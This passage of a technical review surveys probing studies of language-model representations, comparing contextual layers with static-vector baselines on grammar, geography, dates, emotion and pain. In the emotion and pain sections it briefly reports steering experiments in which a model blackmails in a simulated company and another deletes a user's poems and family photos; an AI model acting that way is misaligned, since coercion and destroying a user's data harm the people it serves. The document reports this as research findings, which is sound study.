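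The middle layers did not compensate with better representations of meaning. On a standard collection of embedding tasks, scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity improved in the early layers, dipped or stalled in the middle, and recovered towards the top. Reranking scores, however, hardly changed with depth, and clustering scores generally improved.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also reports that word identity is easy to read in the early layers and harder to read later, but that inflection, such as whether a noun is plural, remains easy to read throughout.

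### When the label belongs to the word

Some depth curves use labels that stay the same for a word in every sentence. For example, Tikhomirova and Wulff predicted ratings of properties such as a word's concreteness or pleasantness. A rise in their curves means that related words have moved into positions that make it easier for a linear probe to predict the ratings of words outside its training set. It cannot mean that the model has computed something about one particular occurrence of a word.

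The extraction method affected the shape of these curves as well as their height. When Tikhomirova and Wulff ran words alone, the curves had sharper and later peaks. With the fixed question or the average over 50 sentences, the curves were flatter and stayed at 80% to 90% of their maximum through much of the network. A researcher who used only isolated words would therefore place a property in a later and narrower range of layers than one who used sentences.

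The choice of score also matters. They subtracted the R-squared for shuffled ratings, which was always negative and as low as −0.58, so a layer can score higher just because its probe overfits the shuffled ratings more. In the encoder models, which like BERT use context from both sides, the best layer fell in the last fifth of the network in 7% of cases by this measure and in 30% by plain R-squared. For left-to-right models the figure was below 1% by either measure, so the evidence for a decline towards the output is stronger in those models.

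Across models, properties of usage such as word frequency tended to peak in earlier layers than pleasantness, concreteness and other aspects of meaning. To compare the models, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated an average depth for each property, giving more weight to layers with higher scores. With vectors averaged over sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.30, and it reached more than 0.70 between models of the same type. This is good evidence for a shared tendency, but the curves are so flat that a later peak often reflects only a small difference in score.

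### Is there a steady path from word to meaning?

Zhao and colleagues' curve for BERT comes closest to a steady progression, with the score rising at every layer. But it covers only one kind of meaning in one encoder, and the probes only had to assign each word to a broad class. In left-to-right models, the best layer can be much earlier. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a 2024 study of Llama 2 in which word meaning was clearest around layers 6 to 8 of 32, whereas in encoders the later layers are usually more informative. A left-to-right model has to predict the next token from the same vector, so its last layers may represent less of the current token's meaning.

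Representations therefore do not shift steadily from word identity to meaning as depth increases. Context affects them from early on, and word identity weakens overall, but it can become harder to decode without meaning becoming easier to decode, and its influence can grow again in later layers. A falling score for word identity is evidence of abstraction only if a separate test shows that the layer represents meaning better.

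## Whether a gap shows grammar or only knowledge of nearby words

A probe can do better on a contextual vector than on layer zero even if the vector contains no grammar. Suppose the vector for "love" in "they love music" and "their love faded" stores only the word itself and the word before it. A probe trained on some tagged examples can memorise that "love" is a verb after "they" and a noun after "their", and so tag it correctly in both sentences. The gap comes entirely from context, but the model has only copied a neighbouring word into the vector, and the probe has learned from the labels which tag that word indicates.

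Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, state this possibility as a "context-only hypothesis", under which the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They treat it like a null hypothesis, which a study should be able to reject before claiming to have found linguistic structure.

Outperforming layer zero does not rule out the hypothesis that a contextual representation captures only nearby words. Layer zero contains no information about neighbouring words, so either this hypothesis or the grammatical explanation would account for a positive gap. Even a large gap does not rule it out, because nearby words can be very informative. For example, Tenney and colleagues' baseline, which used two words of context on either side, closed 79% of the average gap between layer zero and ELMo.

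### Recovering the neighbours

The hypothesis can hold only if a probe can read a word's neighbours from its vector. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested this by training a probe to predict, from the vector of one word, another word up to three places away. The probe had one hidden layer of 64 units, was trained on about 43,000 examples, and chose among 8,282 words.

| Word to name | BERT, best layer | ELMo, layer zero | ELMo, layer one | ELMo, layer two |
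|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 84.8% | 85.0% | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Next word | 62.3% | 12.1% | 43.7% | 33.7% |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 11.3% | 43.9% | 34.9% |
| Two places away | 24.2% | 7.6% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| Three places away | 14.7% | 5.6% | 12.8% | 10.1% |

At BERT's layer zero, which has no context, the probe correctly predicted neighbouring words only 6% to 12% of the time. It could do so because some words have predictable neighbours ("of" often follows "lots"). Accuracy rose to 62.3% for the next word at layer 3 and to 51.2% for the previous word at layer 2. These figures probably understate how useful the stored context is, because predicting "walks" when the next word is "walked" counts as an error, even though "walks" would be almost as good for most grammatical tasks.

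In BERT, a word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover at layers 2 and 3, and words two places away at layer 6. Tagging depends mostly on immediate neighbours and parsing on a wider context, so stored information about nearby words could by itself explain why several studies found parts of speech easiest to read from a model's lower layers and relations across a sentence from higher ones. This is an alternative to the explanation that the model analyses language in stages.

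The experiment shows that the hypothesis is possible, but not that probes for grammar work this way. BERT's vectors are also far from a perfect record of the sentence.

### When layer zero wins

Some researchers give the probe few training examples or few hidden units so that it cannot learn the task by itself. They assume it will then succeed only if the representation already encodes the answer. If they are right, the contextual layer's lead over layer zero should grow as the probe gets weaker.

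Kunz and Kuhlmann found no such growth. They compared BERT's layer zero with layer 6, its best layer for two tasks based on dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. The probe had to label the link in one task and decide whether two words were linked in the other. Layer zero scored higher with up to 1,024 training examples for labels and up to 512 for pairs, and layer 6 overtook it only with more data. Reducing the number of hidden units did not give layer 6 an advantage either, as the two layers scored almost the same with the smallest probes.

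Their explanation is that a probe learns the easiest cues first. At layer zero, "the" has nearly the same vector wherever it occurs, so the probe soon memorises that it is a noun's determiner. At layer 6, the vector for "the" varies with the sentence, and the probe needs more examples to recognise it. An informal look at the results supported this, since the layer-zero probes learned the simplest relations faster. A reversal on a small training set is therefore weak evidence that the contextual layer lacks grammar. It may only show that word identity is harder for a probe to extract from that layer, as Hewitt and Liang suspected of ELMo's second layer.

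Vector size can also decide the result, and ELMo's contextual vectors are twice as long as its layer-zero vectors. In dependency labelling, layer one beat layer zero at every training size. Kunz and Kuhlmann then joined each layer-zero vector to a copy of itself, to match the dimensions without adding information. The duplicated vectors beat layer one until the probe had seen about 2,048 examples. After full training, duplication raised layer zero's score only from 72.7% to 72.9%, while layer one reached 85.7%.

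Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that comparisons with little training data have to control for the number of parameters. The arithmetic of the probe suggests why. With a duplicated vector, its first layer computes

$$W_1 h + W_2 h = (W_1 + W_2)\,h,$$

which is no more expressive than a single matrix. But each training step changes $W_1$ and $W_2$ in the same direction, so their sum moves about twice as far. Duplication therefore works much like a higher learning rate, which helps early in training and matters little by the end.

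### Baselines that contain context

A baseline that includes the neighbouring words is a harder test. Running the sentence through an untrained network gives one such baseline. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this with LSTMs, the kind of recurrent network ELMo uses. Unlike Tenney and colleagues, they drew even the word vectors at random. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on several tasks, including translation and language modelling.

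They tested parts of speech and "supertags", a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the phrases around it. The supertag for "running" in "she was running the office" records that the verb takes an object. The table gives accuracy at layer zero and at the best contextual layer, with the gap in brackets. The trained network is a language model that used context from both sides of a word and was trained on 63 million sentences.

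| Labelled data used | Parts of speech, random | Parts of speech, trained | Supertags, random | Supertags, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.2 → 93.7 (3.5) | 90.6 → 96.9 (6.3) | 71.6 → 85.4 (13.8) | 72.0 → 93.1 (21.1) |
| 10% | 88.3 → 90.5 (2.2) | 90.2 → 96.1 (5.9) | 68.3 → 77.0 (8.7) | 70.7 → 90.1 (19.4) |
| 1% | 79.1 → 74.5 (−4.6) | 89.7 → 94.8 (5.1) | 59.3 → 60.9 (1.6) | 67.5 → 83.9 (16.4) |

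With all the labelled data, the random network's gap on supertags was about two thirds of the trained network's. A researcher who had compared the trained network only with its layer zero could easily have credited the whole 21 points to what it had learned about syntax. With 1% of the data, the random network's advantage almost disappeared on supertags and became a loss on parts of speech, while most of the trained network's gap remained. (One per cent is still several hundred sentences, so this doesn't conflict with the reversals that Kunz and Kuhlmann found on smaller samples.)

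Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recovering neighbouring words from the random network's vectors and memorising the tags that went with each combination, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and these probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. They argued that the trained networks must contain something else. If tagging depended only on knowing the neighbours, probes on the untrained networks should also have been best at tagging, but they were worse than probes on the trained networks.

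This is good evidence against the literal hypothesis, but a looser version could still be true. The trained network might record only that the previous word is something like "they", "we" or "you". A probe would then be worse at naming the neighbour but better at tagging, especially with few examples, because what it learned from "they love" would also apply to "we love". Klafka and Ettinger suggested much the same about the contextual vectors they tested. Such a vector reflects some grammatical knowledge, because sorting words into classes is part of grammar, but it need not represent how the words in the sentence fit together.

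That larger structure was the target of the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed to test whether a model's vectors encode whole dependency trees. In "the dog saw the cat", the tree links each "the" to its noun and both nouns to "saw", so "dog" and "cat" are two links apart. The probe learns one matrix $B$ for all sentences so that the squared distance

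$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

comes as close as possible to the number of links between words $i$ and $j$. To recover a tree, the researchers connect all the words using the smallest total distance and count how many links are right. A similar probe uses the length of each transformed vector to predict how deep the word is in the tree, and so to find the root, usually the main verb.

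Hewitt and Manning wanted baselines that contain useful information for parsing but cannot parse. One links each word to the next. In the example, this gets three of the four links right and misses the one between "saw" and "cat". Another represents each word by a weighted average of all the layer-zero vectors in the sentence, with the weight halving for each step away from that word. A third runs ELMo's layer zero through an LSTM with random weights.

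| Representation | Links correct | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo, layer zero | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Weighted average of layer zero | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Randomised encoder | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer one | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

On links, ELMo scores 50.2 points above layer zero, 28.1 above the chain and 17.2 above the randomised encoder. Layer zero is a particularly poor baseline here because ELMo's layer zero does not encode position, so it gives a probe no information about which words are adjacent. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from the randomised encoder were mostly chains with simple deviations. They took the remaining difference as evidence that ELMo and BERT encode syntax trees in the geometry of their vectors.

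Kunz and Kuhlmann object that a randomised encoder's representations differ from trained ones in ways other than grammar. Training may have compressed the neighbouring words into a form that is easier to use, or favoured different neighbours. It may also have added features that help with parsing without representing a tree. They argue that random word vectors and control tasks are even weaker baselines, since both mainly measure how well the probe can memorise. They doubt that any baseline could show whether a gap reflects grammar until researchers fully understand what the model's vectors contain.

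The objection is sound, but no comparison between representations can meet the standard it sets. The 17-point gap still shows that training made tree distances considerably easier to read, whatever form the information takes. Testing whether that form is grammatical requires changing the sentences as well as the baseline.

### Onions that chop chefs

Most sentences are a poor test of grammar because the words already suggest the answer. If a sentence contains "chef", "chopped" and "onion", the chef is almost certainly the subject. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) looked for sentences where such expectations fail.

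They trained probes with one hidden layer at every layer of BERT and GPT-2 to tell subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind from ordinary sentences. They also trained a baseline probe on the models' word embeddings without position vectors. They used this baseline's predictions to divide the test nouns, rather than subtracting its score. A noun was "prototypical" if its role in the sentence matched the baseline's prediction, and "non-prototypical" if it didn't.

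For prototypical nouns, accuracy was high at layer zero and hardly changed after that. For non-prototypical nouns, the early layers mostly gave the word's usual role, and the correct role became readable only gradually over the first half of the network. Prototypical nouns are much more common, so an average over all nouns hides this change almost completely. Similar averages may affect the wider literature. *The Grammar of Transformers*, a 2026 review of 147 probing studies, finds that reported accuracy tends to be higher for parts of speech and other properties of words than for argument structure, which concerns a verb's participants.

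Part of the rise for non-prototypical nouns comes from how Papadimitriou and colleagues chose them. These are the nouns that the baseline probe got wrong, so a different probe would get some of them right even with no better information. Their next test avoids this problem. They swapped the subject and object in treebank sentences, producing sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". Each pair contains the same words, so an average of layer-zero vectors cannot distinguish the two versions. In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy.

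Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether the probes had learned only that subjects come early in a sentence. They trained and tested probes on sentences whose words they had shuffled slightly, moving none by more than two places. Nouns near the beginning stayed there, but accuracy on non-prototypical nouns fell close to chance.

These tests rule out explanations based on the noun itself, the set of words in the sentence, and rough position, but not explanations based on the order of neighbouring words. In "The onion chopped the chef", "chopped" comes right after "onion", while in the original sentence it comes two places before. If a vector stored its neighbours in order, a probe could tell the two sentences apart, and the light shuffling would destroy that cue as well. However, the probe would have to recognise many verbs that did not occur with its 1,728 training nouns. Exact word identities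 would not be enough for this, so the vectors must at least indicate that the neighbour is a verb.

### Probing nonsense

A probe cannot have memorised combinations of words that do not exist. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used this idea to test probes for dependency trees. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English treebank with made-up words that had the right endings, which left the correct trees unchanged. They named the new sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", whose grammar is easy to follow although many of its words are invented.

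They trained two probes, the structural probe and a "perceptron probe", on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The perceptron probe learns distances between words that give the right tree when the words are connected. The baselines included each model's layer zero and fastText vectors joined to BERT's position vectors. Two other baselines, the chain and the most common links for a sentence of the same length, ignored the words themselves.

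With the perceptron probe, the models found on average 15.4 percentage points fewer links in the nonsense sentences than in the normal ones, but BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of fastText with positions. Results were less favourable with the structural probe, which is scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances. On the nonsense sentences, BERT's lead over the most-common-links baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the chain baseline's 0.584.

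Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that these probes rely partly on meaning, so their scores should not count as evidence about syntax alone. They make no claim about how much syntax the models encode, since the drop in performance may come from the probes. A fair test of the models would also train the probes on nonsense, but Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough invented words to do this. They add that undirected trees without labels are a much-reduced version of syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, but over a billion if each link has a direction and one of 36 labels.

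BERT's remaining lead of 20.4 points over fastText is hard to explain by memorised combinations of content words. But the sentences still contain "the", "of" and "and", as well as endings such as "-ing", all of which can mark grammatical structure locally. The choice of fastText as the baseline matters because, when a tokenizer split a word, the researchers used only the vector of its first piece. At layer zero this vector may lack the ending of an invented word, whereas a later layer can bring in the ending from the next piece. A gap over layer zero would therefore include any gain from combining the pieces.

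Invented words may also disrupt the model simply because they are unfamiliar. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by building nonsense sentences from real words in five languages. It replaces each content word with one that occurs elsewhere in the same grammatical setting, and corrects details such as "a" and "an". Annotators judged 78% of the English results grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method. The figures below give the percentage of words for which a probe trained on normal sentences found both the right link and the right label. Unlike multilingual BERT, mGPT reads left to right.

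| Language | Multilingual BERT, normal → nonsense | mGPT, normal → nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| German | 80.2 → 76.2 | 79.9 → 71.8 |
| French | 70.4 → 66.1 | 64.0 → 57.3 |
| Russian | 69.2 → 66.1 | 69.6 → 63.6 |
| English | 67.9 → 63.8 | 52.2 → 45.7 |
| Arabic | 55.5 → 47.2 | 53.4 → 39.9 |

The probes kept most of their performance and beat every baseline, including the embedding layer and two randomised versions of BERT, by at least 15.9 points. Arps and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning. The English losses are much smaller than the 15.4 points Maudslay and Cotterell found. The two studies use different probes and scores, but the contrast suggests that some of the earlier loss came from strange words rather than missing meaning.

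Their replacement method leaves one lexical cue in place. A noun that fills an object's position was an object somewhere else in the treebank, so the word itself is still a clue to its role. This may be one reason performance dropped less on labels than on links. The embedding-layer baseline also did relatively well on labels.

### Longer distances and larger models

Neighbouring words are least helpful for identifying a verb's subject when the subject is far away and another noun is closer. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the subject of "moves" is "mouse", but "cat" is closer. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues generated 80,000 controlled sentences of this and other kinds in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025). They used layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large to test the structural probe and an extended version that also predicts the direction and type of each grammatical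 link.

Even a single competing noun misled the extended probe, which tended to link the verb to both nouns and produced more wrong analyses than correct ones. Without a competing noun, accuracy still fell by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 when adverbs separated the subject and verb by three words, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that the probes don't depend much on familiar word sequences. On ordinary text, the probes still did far better than a baseline that used only distance.

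A probe that relies on nearby words would likely make errors of this kind, and they occur in models about twenty times the size of BERT-large. Diego-Simón and colleagues list several possible causes. Most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, so the probe may have learned a bias toward short links that is absent from the model. The model may also encode syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts, or fail to represent the structure accurately. Reading direction could contribute too. Llama and Mistral compute the vector for "mouse" without using the verb, which comes later, so only the verb's vector can reflect the link between the two words. BERT uses the words on both sides, and it made somewhat fewer of these errors.

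Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, applied the swapping test to whole sentences in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with its passive form, which has the same meaning, and with "The author saved the lawyer", which has the opposite meaning. In all four models, the vector for the original sentence was more similar to the vector for the swapped sentence than to the one for the passive, whereas people judged the passive to be closer.

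A few numbers in a vector could encode the roles without much effect on overall similarity, so Denning and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on pairs of sentences. The sentences described someone giving something to someone else in twelve different constructions, and the classifier had to decide whether the roles matched. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the attention weights of one component in BERT's layer 11 gave 79%. BERT can therefore identify the roles, but they appear to have little influence on its sentence vectors.

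The low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a linear classifier is poorly suited to judging whether two sentences have the same giver. Suppose one number in each vector is 1 if the man is the giver and −1 if the woman is. The classifier received the difference between two vectors, so this number would be 0 for matching pairs and either 2 or −2 for opposite pairs. No single threshold separates 0 from both 2 and −2. A linear probe that predicted the giver in each sentence separately would get every answer right.

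*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) comes closer to that simpler question. It gives a model a sentence, asks "Who treated someone?" and compares the probabilities of the answers "doctor" and "lawyer". The score is the logarithm of their ratio, so it is positive when the model assigns "doctor" the higher probability.

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Gives treatment | 8.75 |
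| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Gives treatment | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Receives treatment | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Receives treatment | −2.38 |

The sign of the score matches the doctor's role in all four sentences, wherever the doctor appears. The negative scores are much smaller in magnitude, perhaps because the lexical prior that doctors usually treat people still affects the size of the score. Averaged over the two positions, switching the doctor's role changes the score by about 10, whereas switching the position within a role changes it by 0.4 or 1.4. The model therefore uses more than the set of words or their rough order, although in sentences this short the verb is always close to both nouns.

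Answers of this kind measure what a model does with a sentence, which probe scores can predict poorly. For each sentence, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) checks whether a structural probe finds the link that a grammatical choice depends on and whether the model prefers the grammatical version. The probe's results did not explain the model's choices. So a probe that links "moves" to "cat" is not good evidence that the model would choose the wrong verb form after "The mouse by the cats".

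## Static vectors against claims about places, dates, pain and emotion

A probe that succeeds at a test of grammar may be relying only on the words themselves or their neighbours. A broader version of this objection applies to claims about what models represent of the world. Names of cities in the same country occur near the same words in text, as do names of people who lived in the same century. A probe could therefore estimate a city's latitude from the vocabulary associated with its name. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this explanation by rerunning analyses from three research groups with static embeddings in place of a language model's vectors.

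### The original claims

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether language models learn only superficial statistics or something closer to a map and a timeline. They collected six sets of names, including 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. They ran each name through Llama 2 and trained linear probes on the vector of its last token to predict coordinates or year of death. With the 70-billion-parameter model, R-squared was 0.91 for places and 0.84 for historical figures, and probes with a hidden layer did little better.

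They also considered whether the model records only which country a place is in, while the probe learns each country's coordinates from the labels. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the training data and measured the share of other predictions that fell closer to a place's true position than its own prediction did. For the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they left out a century of historical figures, the share barely changed. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes position.

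Gurnee and Tegmark sought causal evidence by looking for single neurons that track time or place. Fixing one time neuron at different values changed the decade that Llama 2 7B predicted for a famous song, film and book. They concluded that these models have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, attributes "functional emotions" to Claude but does not claim that Claude feels anything. As Barenholtz describes it, the team chose 171 emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing them, but told it never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors over its stories and subtracted the average for the other emotions. They then steered the model by adding the resulting vectors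 to its internal vectors while it ran. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that strengthening the "desperate" vector and suppressing the "calm" one raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, and that steering the opposite way lowered it to 0%.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, searched 25 open models for a representation of pain that differs from fear and from negative feeling in general. They wrote 200 short texts, each ending in "I feel:". Half described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, and the other half described things like fear, anger or sunlight on the skin. The pain direction is the difference between the two average vectors,

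$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{control}},$$

after removal of the main directions in which the control texts vary. A text's score is the length of its vector along $v$. On held-out texts these scores had an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the model. In 420 conversations, the direction also responded to insults and other harm aimed at the model but not to the user's own suffering. When they steered a version of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters along it, the model chose to delete a user's poems and family photos over the user's spam in 94% of trials. Without steering it never did.

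### Places and dates without a language model

Liétard and colleagues compared language models with static vectors on geography in 2021. According to Barenholtz, they found BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 no better than word2vec at predicting the coordinates of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that these models were too small, since the largest had 345 million parameters, but they did not test static vectors on their own dataset, which is much larger. Barenholtz did, using the same training and test items and the same kind of linear probe. The scores below are R-squared values, and the layer for each language model was chosen without the test data.

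| Vector for each name | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2vec, average of the words | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer zero, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer zero, average of the tokens | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 2.8B, chosen layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 7B, chosen layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

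GloVe explains about half of the variance, although the only processing is averaging the word vectors in each name. To find out what the probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place name depends on where the place is. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to American universities such as "purdue". Similarity to a single word had a correlation of up to 0.45 with a coordinate.

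The choice of baseline matters most for dates. Llama's gap for year of death is 0.47 when the baseline is the last token at layer zero, but only 0.26 when it is the average of all the name's tokens. For latitude, the gap shrinks only from 0.39 to 0.35. First names and titles presumably help to date a person, and the last token usually doesn't include them.

The model received each name without a surrounding sentence, so this gap comes from what the layers do with the name itself. For example, they can identify which place or person it refers to and retrieve facts about it, such as Lyon's latitude. A surrounding sentence would probably have added little, since Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference to the probe's score.

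### Vectors for the right place or person

An average of word vectors cannot distinguish two towns with the same name. To measure how much this matters, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which provides a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is trained to predict the words around links to its article and the other articles it is linked with. The following comparison uses only the 89% of places and 63% of figures that had such entity vectors.

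| Vector | R-squared, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R-squared, year of death | Median error, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

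The entity vectors match Pythia's R-squared on places, and their R-squared on dates is statistically indistinguishable from Llama's. But their median error on places is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama's. The two measures give different results because R-squared depends on squared errors, so a few large mistakes count heavily. Suppose one probe is 10 degrees off for each of ten places, while another is 2 degrees off for nine of them and 31 degrees off for the tenth. Their squared errors add up to 1,000 and 997, so they have almost the same R-squared, but the median error is 10 degrees for the first and 2 for the second. Pythia is therefore much more accurate on a typical place but must make more very large mistakes, perhaps by confusing one place with another.

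Barenholtz acknowledges that the entity vectors also have two advantages. Each vector is already matched to the right referent, whereas a language model has to infer the referent from the name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. An article about a town usually links to the article about its country, so training probably comes close to supplying the country as well. Barenholtz therefore treats the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to produce most of the probe's score once the place or person is identified.

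### Sorting into countries or ordering on a map

Word associations should indicate a place's country well, since places in one country share a language, institutions and a currency. They should be less helpful for ordering places within the country, whereas a map would do both. Barenholtz argues that Llama's remaining advantage over static vectors lies mostly in sorting places by country.

The main evidence comes from an "oracle" that is given each place's country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. It reaches an R-squared of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the vectors. An oracle given each person's century reaches an R-squared that rounds to 1.00 for year of death. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude is only 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, the correlation for year of death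 is 0.12 for Llama and 0.05 for GloVe.

However, low correlations within groups are also what one would expect from a map or timeline that is merely imprecise. A timeline with a typical error of about a century cannot order people well within a single century. To estimate the effect, suppose a model's vectors contain the true value plus random noise of the same size everywhere. If $w$ is the share of the variance that lies within groups, the expected correlation within groups is

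$$r = \sqrt{\frac{w}{w + (1-R^2)/R^2}}.$$

The share $w$ is 0.04 for latitude within countries and 0.004 for year of death within centuries.

| Vectors | Latitude within countries: expected | Measured | Year of death within centuries: expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

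For dates, the measured correlations are almost exactly what a blurred timeline would produce, so they are not evidence against one. For places, all three models have lower correlations than a blurred map would produce. GloVe has the largest relative shortfall and Llama the smallest, which supports Barenholtz's account more strongly for the static vectors than for Llama. The calculation is rough, because a model's errors are surely larger for obscure places than for famous ones.

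Llama's vectors also contain more information about order within countries than the original probe used. That probe minimised its total error on data where countries account for nearly all the variance, so it mostly learned to tell countries apart. Barenholtz removed country membership from the vectors, which amounts to subtracting each country's average, and trained a new probe on what was left. R-squared necessarily fell, to 0.01 or less, because at most 4% of the variance remained to explain. But the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude.

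Static vectors capture part of this order within countries. Regressing out what they predict beyond country membership lowered the two correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. Most of the order within countries therefore cannot be predicted linearly from GloVe. The same method produces a larger but less informative drop if country membership is not removed first. Llama's R-squared on coordinates then falls from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the static vectors, largely because both kinds of vector identify the country.

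Leaving whole groups out of training gives mixed results. When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, every representation did worse than always guessing the average coordinates of the test places. Llama's R-squared was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe's was −0.52 and −0.89. Gurnee and Tegmark had better results when they left out single countries, but a missing country usually has neighbours in the training data. Without the Americas, the training data has no longitudes in that range, so a probe has to extrapolate.

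Dates worked better. With one of five periods left out at a time, R-squared was 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors. The most useful case is the period from 1600 to 1814, because the training data still included earlier and later people. The median error for that period was 97 years for Llama and 183 for GloVe. If the vectors contained only a separate label for each century, the probe would have no basis for dating people from a century missing from the training data. Llama's result is therefore fairly good evidence of a graded timeline, and GloVe seems to have a less precise one.

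Gurnee and Tegmark's data allow a finer test of the map, with about 20,000 places within New York City, where knowing the country does not help. R-squared was only 0.22 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but 0.36 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Barenholtz did not run static vectors on these places or test any model larger than 7 billion parameters, and both models tested date from 2023. Much larger and newer models may order places better.

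A richer baseline could also narrow the gap. GloVe assigns one vector to all the senses of a word, averaging word vectors discards word order, and GloVe learned from far less text than Llama. GloVe's smaller vectors are not the main problem, since Llama still scored 0.86 and 0.87 on places when Barenholtz compressed its vectors to the same 300 dimensions. But the more a baseline learns from text, the more it resembles a language model. If a very rich baseline matched Llama, one could conclude either that Llama has only word associations or that sufficiently detailed associations amount to a map. Barenholtz leaves open whether Llama's advantage is a difference of degree or of kind.

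### Pain

Barenholtz repeated the pain analysis on the original sentences, using averaged static vectors. In the third version of their paper, in October 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues responded by also applying static vectors to their conversations. They credit Barenholtz with the idea. The first five rows below come from Barenholtz's comparison and the last two from the reply.

| Test | Language models | Static vectors |
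|---|---|---|
| AUC, pain against controls | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| AUC, pain against intense positive experiences | Separate in every model | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Cosine with fear, original method | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Cosine with fear, both measured from neutral sentences | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Cosine with sadness | 0.38 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Cosine between pain directions from two sets of sentences | 0.61 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
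| Harm to the model minus the user's suffering | 1.03 | −0.44 to 0.30 |

The two sides agree that static vectors separate painful sentences from the controls quite well, and that the low cosine between the pain and fear directions is partly an artefact. The original method subtracts the average of controls that include fear, which by construction pushes the pain direction away from fear. When both directions are measured relative to neutral sentences, they overlap heavily in both language models and static vectors.

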